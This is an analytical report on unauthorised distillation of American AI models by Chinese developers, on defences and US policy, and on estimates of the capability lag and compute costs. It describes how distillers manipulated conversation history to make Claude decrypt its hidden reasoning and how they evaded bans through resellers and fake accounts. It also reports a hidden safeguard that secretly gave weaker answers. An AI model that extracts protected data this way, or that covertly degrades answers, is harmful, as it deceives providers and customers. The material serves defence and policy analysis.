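American companies could protect their methods better, although even the strictest measures would not hide what their products do. At the highest of the five levels in the 2026 RAND report, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

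The table compares the four routes. "Leader" means the American companies and their government.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it must add | How quickly the copy ages | How easily the leader can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training data that carries some of the teacher's skills | A strong base model, reinforcement learning and chips | Falls behind with each new American model, unless the developer distils again or improves it by other means | Partly; it can block accounts, but honest customers need the same access |
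| Stolen weights | One complete version, without the owner's filters | Chips to run it and some engineering | Falls behind when the owner trains a better model, but stays useful as a teacher | Feasible against most attackers; very hard against the most capable states |
| Published weights | One complete version, under a licence | Chips to run it, safeguards and any local adaptation | Falls behind unless the developer keeps publishing | It can withhold American models, but cannot recall existing copies or stop Chinese releases |
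| Know-how | Methods for building or improving many models | Data, engineers and usually a great deal of compute | From weeks to years, depending on the method | Hardest; people change jobs, and a product shows that its method works |

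## Attempts to stop unauthorised distillation

An American company that sells access to its model has to give honest customers useful answers, and a distiller can train on those same answers. The company can hide part of what the model writes, try to identify distillers, or sell to fewer people. These defences all make the product worse for honest customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Most American developers hide their models' reasoning traces, but customers' software often still has to carry them. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block alongside the answer. When the customer asks a follow-up question, the software sends back the whole conversation, including the block, so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how distillers take advantage of this by editing the messages that came before a block, which could get Claude to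 decrypt its reasoning and print it.

The API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, instructions and tools that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the block and Claude answers without it. On several models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller who loses an account cannot reuse its blocks from an unlinked one.

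Many legitimate programs also edit conversations. A programming assistant may shorten old messages to save space or add a tool halfway through a task, and its developers may now have to rewrite the code that does this. Until they do, they can have the API drop the blocks, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. An older account is therefore worth more to a distiller. Distillers can also still train on a model's answers when its reasoning is hidden. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a small student model improved at mathematics by learning from American models that showed only summaries of their reasoning.

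### Recognising a distiller

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time. A single account may reveal very little, so Anthropic has to notice what accounts have in common. The 28.8 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba average only about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

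Resellers, which CNAS calls "transfer stations", make unauthorised distillation harder to stop. They sell unauthorised access to American models, and the most popular seller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Many of their customers only want help with programming or translation, and these requests hide those of distillers. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

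There are also lawful intermediaries, such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to whichever provider offers the best price or performance. The provider may see only OpenRouter's account. A distiller can run similar software on its own machines, and then the provider has no intermediary to ask who is sending the requests.

Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, so a provider that banned every flagged account would lose roughly ten honest customers for each distiller it caught.

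Checking identities before opening accounts prevents some unauthorised distillation. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic has tightened verification for the kinds of access that fraudulent accounts used most. Stricter checks also make it harder for legitimate applicants to get access, and a distiller can get around them by buying credentials from someone who has already passed.

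A provider can also send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model instead of banning the customer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the customer. This harms a wrongly flagged customer less than a ban would, but it still gives a distiller a capable teacher. Guha and colleagues found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

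Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard. If a request seemed to concern building frontier language models, Claude gave a less useful answer without saying so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) suggests that the secrecy was meant to hinder automated attacks, which try many wordings and learn from which ones a filter blocks. But it also meant that researchers could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, or report a false alarm. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and said it had made "the wrong trade-off", WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

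### Answers that teach less

Another approach is to alter the answers themselves. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. Before the teacher chooses each token, the software estimates how much training on that token would harm the stand-in, and makes harmful tokens somewhat more likely:

pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T + λ · dᵢ)

As before, zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i and T is the temperature. The new term contains dᵢ, the estimated harm to a student, and λ, which sets how much that harm counts.

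In the ferry example, the teacher gave "river" a probability of 95.0% and "lake" 4.7%. Suppose the software calculates that "lake" would mislead a student and adds 2 to its score. The probabilities become 73.0% and 26.8%, so honest customers would read about a lake more than a quarter of the time. A provider would have to keep λ small enough that customers don't mind, which also limits the harm to the student.

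The real student may also differ from the stand-in. A distiller can discard wrong answers when a computer can check them, as in mathematics, but this would not catch misleading reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Just Security reports that Anthropic is developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for training, but does not identify them.

Fingerprinting marks answers while leaving them useful. The provider uses a secret key to make some word choices slightly more common. No single answer looks odd, but the pattern shows up over thousands of answers, and a student model trained on them may reproduce it. Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude carry an accidental fingerprint of this kind.

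A fingerprint can provide evidence that a particular model learned from Claude, which account logs cannot, but it does not prevent distillation. A distiller could weaken the fingerprint by having another model rewrite the answers. It could also say that it had picked up fingerprinted text from public web pages, as DeepSeek said of the OpenAI text in V3's training data. The provider would then need to show that the fingerprint was too strong to have come from public web pages.

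### Pooling the evidence

A distiller can query the same American model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each company will see only part of the campaign. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their questions or the answers with the model's developer. If the companies share information, they have a better chance of recognising that several small customers belong to one campaign.

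AI developers have begun to share information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The think tank CNAS suggests that members exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies with matching or similar codes would know that they were probably facing the same campaign, without showing each other their customers' text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so members would need a kind that stays similar when distillers slightly vary their prompts.

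Membership was incomplete when CNAS wrote in June. The most obvious absence was xAI, whose Grok 4 is among the models that American agencies say DeepSeek distilled. Legal concerns also slow the exchange of information, because competitors who share customer information risk breaking antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its users. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may share signals that contain no customer text.

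Companies that share information will still have to decide what counts as suspicious. According to the Forum's own issue brief, every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. A shared database could therefore spread one company's false alarm to all the others, and an honest customer might lose access to several models at once.

### Keeping the best models back

The strongest defence is to keep outsiders from querying the model, as Anthropic does with its unreleased "Model 2". Releasing it only to a few chosen customers is nearly as effective, because the developer knows who they are and can watch how they use it. Anthropic did this with its first Mythos models, though its stated reason was the risk of cyberattacks. Outsiders still got into Mythos Preview with a contractor's key.

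A company that withholds a model to prevent distillation also gives up revenue from legitimate customers. Frontier companies pay for their research largely through subscriptions and API fees. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development from 2024 to early 2026. A developer can recover some of the value of an unreleased model by using it to write code and build the next one, but this brings in no money from customers.

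If one company holds back its best model while a rival sells a similar one, customers can move to the rival, and distillers can copy the rival's model instead. Restricted release therefore works best if all the leading companies do it, or if one company is so far ahead that nobody else sells anything comparable. It also limits which foreign governments, including allied ones, can use the best models.

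### Breach of contract, fraud and theft

The clearest legal complaint against distillers is that they broke the terms they had accepted, though American officials often call distillation theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the legal research group LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) explains why the other legal claims fit distillation badly.

American copyright law protects human authorship, so an AI company does not own the copyright in text just because its model wrote it. The model's code may be protected, but a distiller does not copy it. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method either. Trade-secret law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers.

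The trade-secret claim is the least weak of these. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let an insurance software company pursue such a claim over the mass collection of quotes that were individually public, but the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj accepted in July that the argument would be stronger if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic has since described a common technique for extracting it. The company does not say how much reasoning anyone obtained, but it can at least argue that the encrypted reasoning was a secret it tried to keep.

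Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing information one is allowed to see does not break this law, so violating a website's terms is generally not enough. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban has a weaker defence, because the provider has withdrawn their access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records.

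It is easier to make a legal case about the fake accounts than about the training. But Just Security expects that the United States would struggle to enforce criminal charges against people in China, and an American company would have similar trouble collecting damages there.

### The April memo and the House bill

The White House set out its response on 23 April in memo NSTM-4. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, lists its four commitments: to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, help develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren thought these reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese developers, and criticised the memo for leaving out export controls on chips.

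H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the organisations behind them. The committee that controls the Entity List would have to decide formally whether to add each organisation. Foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The bill would also authorise sanctions that block a company's assets and its dealings with Americans.

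The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging its passage (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

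### Why the Entity List is not enough

The government can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. By mid-October, it had not done so in response to the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department had already added Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI has released several strong models since then, so a listing does not necessarily put a developer out of business.

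The export rules apply to items such as chips, software and technical information. CNAS wrote in June that the Commerce Department does not count cloud computing or a model's API answers as such items. An American company might therefore still be allowed to sell API access to a listed company, although it would have to check the customer and might damage its reputation. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate both cloud computing and API access. A rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, which is different from buying a model's answers.

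CNAS and Just Security both propose an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president would declare a national emergency over distillation and could then forbid Americans to provide AI services to named foreign companies. CNAS would start with full sanctions on the resellers and a ban on services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued distilling, they would face full sanctions too. Full sanctions would also cover any company at least half owned by a sanctioned developer, making them harder to evade through a subsidiary.

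Such an order remained a proposal in mid-October, when Zhou found no comprehensive executive policy aimed at distillation. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that much of the disruption would fall on businesses and governments that already rely on Chinese AI. For example, a ministry in a third country could keep its downloaded copy of Kimi but might lose its cloud provider if the provider feared sanctions for working with Moonshot.

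### The case for narrower rules

Lambert has warned that broad rules would harm academic researchers and American companies that build on Chinese open models. A government rule that treated every descendant of a distilled model as stolen property could cover Thinking Machines' Inkling, which learned partly from Kimi K2.5, even though Thinking Machines had followed Kimi's licence.

In the bill, U.S. Congress members describe training within a model owner's terms as a legitimate research method. But companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so this definition would give them a say in whom the government punishes. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill, describes a narrower proposal to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company named. That would cover the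 campaigns Anthropic describes but not a student who trains a small model on answers from an ordinary account.

Sokhansanj also wants the government to study how much distillation contributes before it adopts stronger measures. CNAS replies that policymakers cannot wait for complete information. Both have a point, because the measures differ so much in the harm they could do. Action against fake accounts is worthwhile even if distillation helps Chinese developers only a little. Sanctions that could provoke a trade conflict need better evidence that distillation matters than anyone has yet published.

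### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Kevin Xu, a technology investor who writes about Chinese AI, thinks cutting Chinese developers off from American models would set them back only temporarily. The first reports that the defences were having an effect came in late November.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, that month. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new restrictions on computing could push the release into early 2027 or later. Given these dates, the safeguards explain at most part of a one- or two-month delay, and the computing restrictions would cause any further delay.

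Moonshot also slowed down, according to a person familiar with the company. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that it switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Google's and Meta's latest releases were good enough to be attractive substitutes, so defences at only two companies are much less effective than the same defences at all of them. Here too, access to chips may matter more. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, and expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

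This evidence is thin, because it comes from a few anonymous people and developers often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said its new design let it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, a developer that loses one source of training data can make up some of the loss through its own research.

Nine days before the reports of delays, Reuters found that Chinese use of distillation was still spreading. Both can be true, because a factory or hospital can distil a small specialised model from many different teachers, including Chinese ones, whereas Moonshot and Z.AI need the newest American models to learn skills that no open-weight model yet has. The defences of late 2026 seem to have made distilling those American models harder, but it is too early to tell whether Moonshot and Z.AI will find a way round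 them.

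## How long an American lead lasts

A two-month delay at Z.AI or Moonshot costs China more when American models are improving quickly. A simple model makes the connection explicit:

lag = wait for access + time to collect data + time to train and release

gap in ability ≈ lag × the leader's rate of progress

Distillers don't have to wait for access if the leader sells a new model to everyone as soon as it is ready, but otherwise the wait can be long. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the dates for one case. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, selected customers got the model on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable, on 9 June. A distiller with only public access therefore waited up to three and a half months.

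Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude took 45 days, and Epoch AI allows about three months for a training run. On these figures, a follower with immediate access would be about four and a half months behind. A follower that first had to wait as long as the public did for Fable 5 would be about eight months behind. A developer can save time by starting from a model it already has. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with further post-training.

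### From points to months

The second line of the model needs a scale for ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many tests into one. It relies on item response theory, which assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability and two properties of the test. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the ability needed to score 50%, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

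SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap corresponds to about four months. This estimate is very uncertain. When scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's score from the first few test results in July, the 90% confidence interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equivalent to nearly four months of progress.

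Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 16 points above Kimi K3. The same calculation converts that gap to almost 14 months, which is too long, partly because Kimi K3 was no longer the best Chinese model by then. American progress had also sped up. The best score rose 11 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or about 26 points a year, so dividing by the old average of 14 points a year overstates the Chinese lag.

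A safer way to measure the lead is to look up when an American model first reached the follower's level. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July. By the release of Fable 5.2, it was eight or nine months behind.

Raschka applied the same method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, using a different scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was about one and a half times as long as its lag by Raschka's method. If the same ratio held for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag on the ECI would be four or five months in early December. This estimate is rough, but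 far more plausible than 14 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates are longer. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary, says Epoch AI's tracking shows the best Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average, and only about four at times. CAISI, the American testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it eight months behind the US frontier (dig.watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

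| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days |
| Epoch AI, reported by 祁 | Best models over several years | About 7 months on average |
| CAISI, reported by dig.watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's main index | Kimi K3, at announcement | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, using the ECI | Kimi K3, at announcement | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
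| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release of weights | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release of weights | 64 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Suppose Moonshot released a model every six months, and each was two months behind on arrival. The lag would rise from two months to eight between releases, so someone writing on launch day would report two months, while the long-run average would be five. If Moonshot released only once a year, as it fears it might without foreign chips, the average would be eight months even if each model was still two months behind on arrival. The lag for China as a whole varies less, because several companies release models at different times.

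Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. Claims in July that China had caught up relied heavily on the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests covered images or agentic work, and none covered cybersecurity or, in scaling01's judgment, serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

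In November 2025, CAISI found similar differences in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, almost level with GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40.0% on a set of hacking exercises, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% in October. Such percentages can shrink simply because the tests have become too easy. For example, suppose two models are five ECI points apart. On a test with *a* = 0.1 where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 62%. On a test with the same *a* that is 30 points easier, they score 95% and 97%. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science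 test GPQA from its index in September because it had become too easy.

All these measures describe the past, but a government deciding whether to wait for a copy needs to know how long a follower will take to match today's best model. scaling01 put Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI and estimated that, if trends continued, a Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic gave selected customers access to Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that this estimate was too long. Less than seven months after those customers got access, it was already better on the scale Raschka uses than Claude Fable 5, a model of about Mythos Preview's ability.

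### How the gap widened in late 2026

From late July, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that on 24 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index from 12 points to 3. Three days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index. On the revised index, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

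| Date and tests | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October, old tests | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, new tests | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Early December, new tests | 65 | 47 | 18 |

虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten by early December. MiniMax's new M4 (twelfth) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (thirteenth) tied for the best Chinese score. In January, the best Chinese model had been fifth, only 4 points behind the leader on the tests used then.

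The gap grew by 15 points in about six weeks. The switch to new tests added 9 points. The other 6 came afterwards, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The Chinese increase probably comes from a minor revision of the index, since the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 46 to 47.

The 9 points are still some evidence about the models. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45%, so developers have less opportunity to train for it. The new tests also set longer, more realistic tasks. In one, a model has to change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change, and another consists of scientific research tasks.

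Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was in both versions of the index. But it scored 34% on the new science tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot may have trained for the familiar test, or its model may be better at programming than at science.

Harder tests also spread the scores out. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 questions in a physics test because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could solve all 30 easier questions, the same answers on the other 40 would give a gap of about 15 points on the full set. The new index is better at telling the best models apart, but comparing its gaps with January's makes the gap seem to have changed more than it did.

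The 6 points are cleaner evidence of divergence, but they cover only a few weeks in which all three leading American companies released new models. Another strong Chinese release could win back as much, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in October. Other Chinese developers also improved quickly, including Z.AI, whose GLM-5.4 scored 42 in December, 10 points more than its predecessor.

Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A shorter lag can still produce a larger gap if the leader speeds up. A 95-day lag is a gap of 3.6 ECI points when the leader gains 14 points a year, while a 64-day lag is a gap of 4.6 points when the leader gains 26. So far, the gap seems to have widened more because American progress sped up than because Chinese progress slowed.

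### AI that speeds up its makers' research

American AI models may be improving faster because companies now use them to help develop the next ones. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to 祁, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but could not rule out other causes.

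How a speed-up affects the American lead depends on whether followers speed up too. The table shows each case over one year, starting from the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A speed-up of 1.9 times raises the rate of progress from 14 points a year to about 27.

| Case | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue at 14 points a year | 5 points | 4 months |
| Leader speeds up and the follower keeps the same lag | 9.5 points | 4 months |
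| Leader speeds up and the follower continues at 14 | 18 points | 8 months |

The second case fits a follower that relies largely on copying, because better American models make better teachers. The third case becomes more likely if American companies block distillation and keep their best models for internal use.

虎嗅网 reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model development tasks under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that AI agents at OpenAI did 0.5 working days of work per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October, but that the number of experiments per active experimenter in the four weeks to 18 October was only 1.68 times the 2025 level. Experiments also need chips, so extra AI labour probably helps a company most when it has plenty of chips. 虎嗅网 cites a forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to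 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of the year, about 5 times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

Followers can also use AI for research. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and efficient programs save time and money in experiments. A Chinese developer whose AI is four months behind is at a serious disadvantage only if AI became much better at helping with research in those four months. The developer can also use American models, unless their makers withhold them.

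Epoch AI judged in April that such research gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. METR's estimate suggests that the change is already under way at Anthropic.

### What cheaper computing does for a follower

Better methods and chips keep lowering the cost of a given ability. At the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no way to copy would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to reach the leader's present level. Chinese companies' actual lag is much shorter, so they must make up most of the difference in other ways, including their own research. If distillation cut the compute the follower needs to a third, the wait would fall to 14 months, and a cut to a sixth would reduce it to six months.

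Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that cheaper compute helps followers match abilities that leaders already have, while leaders use it to reach new ones. In the example, the leader still has ten times as much compute as the follower after 27 months, and can use the better methods on all of it. Cheaper compute therefore limits how long the leader is alone in having any one ability, but it does not by itself bring the follower closer to the leader.

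Leaders can also use better methods to compete on price. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the revised index, 58, at $10.04 per task. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57 at $1.01 per task. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task. Buyers now have less reason to accept a weaker Chinese model to save money, although they cannot download GPT-6.2 Sol.

Any other country that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November was also 64 days behind the best public American model, without training a model of its own. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. If Moonshot stopped publishing Kimi's weights, other countries' lag could grow by months even if China's did not.

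More Chinese chips would shorten the lag by reducing China's compute disadvantage. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. Epoch is less certain about the longer run. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said the gap may be widening.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. The Soviet Union still didn't test it until August 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build the plants to turn it into plutonium. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months did not have to build a new industry first. A country copying a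 frontier model is in a similar position if it already has enough chips, but if it has to make them, its position is closer to the Soviet Union's.

The comparison has limits. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, while the Soviet Union needed more plutonium for every bomb. A bomb of the 1945 design was also still a terrible weapon in 1949, whereas a four-year-old AI model is of little use against a current one in a contest such as finding software flaws. The American monopoly on the bomb ended with a single Soviet test, but an American lead in AI can last for years even if Chinese developers match each model within months.

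### If American companies slowed down

The lag also depends on what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if those companies deliberately slowed down to work on safety. They separate the abilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. The first kind would keep improving during an American slowdown, while progress on much of the second would slow too.

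If American progress stopped with China five ECI points behind, and China could keep gaining 14 points a year on its own, it would catch up in about four months. If half of China's progress depended on new American models, catching up would take almost nine months. The more China's progress depends on copying, the longer the United States could pause without losing its lead.

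## What other countries need, and what they are building

A downloaded frontier model is a very large file. To run it, a country needs chips with enough memory to hold the file and enough speed to serve everyone who wants to use the model. Kimi K3 is a good example because anyone can download it and look up its size and design.

### The machines for one copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, or half a byte, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the American chipmaker AMD (2026), because the four-bit format adds a scaling number for each small group of weights and Moonshot keeps some parts of the network at higher precision.

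Nearly all the weights belong to "experts", small networks inside the larger one. Most layers contain 896 of them, and each token passes through only 16, plus two that every token shares. According to NVIDIA (2026), only 104 billion weights are active for any one token. This saves much of the calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must be kept in memory.

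AMD ran one copy of the model on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gibibytes of memory each. The weights took up 191 gibibytes per chip, and a single conversation of a million tokens would need about 14 more. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its GB300 chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the closely related B300 at roughly $40,000, so the eight chips for one copy would cost about $320,000, which many universities could afford.

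AMD checked only that the setup gave correct answers, using 1,319 school mathematics problems, and made no claims about its speed. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, as the cloud vendor Spheron notes. Later models may also be much larger. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion weights. If these were stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, they would take up about 5.6 terabytes and need three of AMD's eight-chip machines.

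### Ten million daily users

Suppose a government wants to offer Kimi K3 as a chat assistant that ten million people use every day. The number of chips it needs depends mostly on how much text those people send and receive.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Each person makes 10 a day | 100 million a day |
| Tokens | The model reads 2,000 and writes 1,000 per request | 300 billion a day |
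| Busiest time | Twice the daily average | 6.9 million tokens a second |
| Calculation | Two operations per active weight per token | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second |
| Chips | B300s, running at 5% of their peak speed of 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 2,140 |
| Power | 2.6 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment | About 5.6 megawatts |

The chips would cost about $86 million, or less than $9 per user, not counting servers, networking and buildings. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $5 million a year.

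The 5% is the least certain figure in the table. Chips run far below their peak speed when a model generates text, because they are idle much of the time while weights load from memory. A skilled team could exceed 5%, but an inexperienced one might reach only 2%, which would raise the number of chips needed to about 5,350.

The power figure comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which gives a little over 10 gigawatts for all the world's AI chips in January 2026. An H100 equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Dividing the power by 15 million gives about 0.67 kilowatts per equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has the performance of 3.9 H100s. Using 0.67 kilowatts per equivalent probably overstates the power that a B300 needs, because newer chips do more work per watt.

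Chat also costs much less than agents would. If each of the ten million people had an agent that worked on programming or paperwork all day, it might process 3 million tokens instead of 30,000. The government would then need about 214,000 chips costing $8.6 billion, and 560 megawatts of power. Storing text that the agents reread would reduce this considerably, but a country that can afford a national chatbot may still be unable to afford an agent for everyone.

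### What training would take

Training uses about six operations per active weight for every token, three times as many as inference. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained Kimi K3 on. If it used 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, pre-training took about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training keeps chips busier than inference does, so the next table assumes a B300 runs at 10% of its peak speed on the two training tasks.

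| Task | B300 chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 | Continuous |
| Fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens | 256 | About 5 hours |
| Serve ten million chat users | 2,140 | Continuous |
| Pre-train a model of the same design on 45 trillion tokens | 2,700 | Three months |
| Run an agent for each of ten million people | 214,000 | Continuous |

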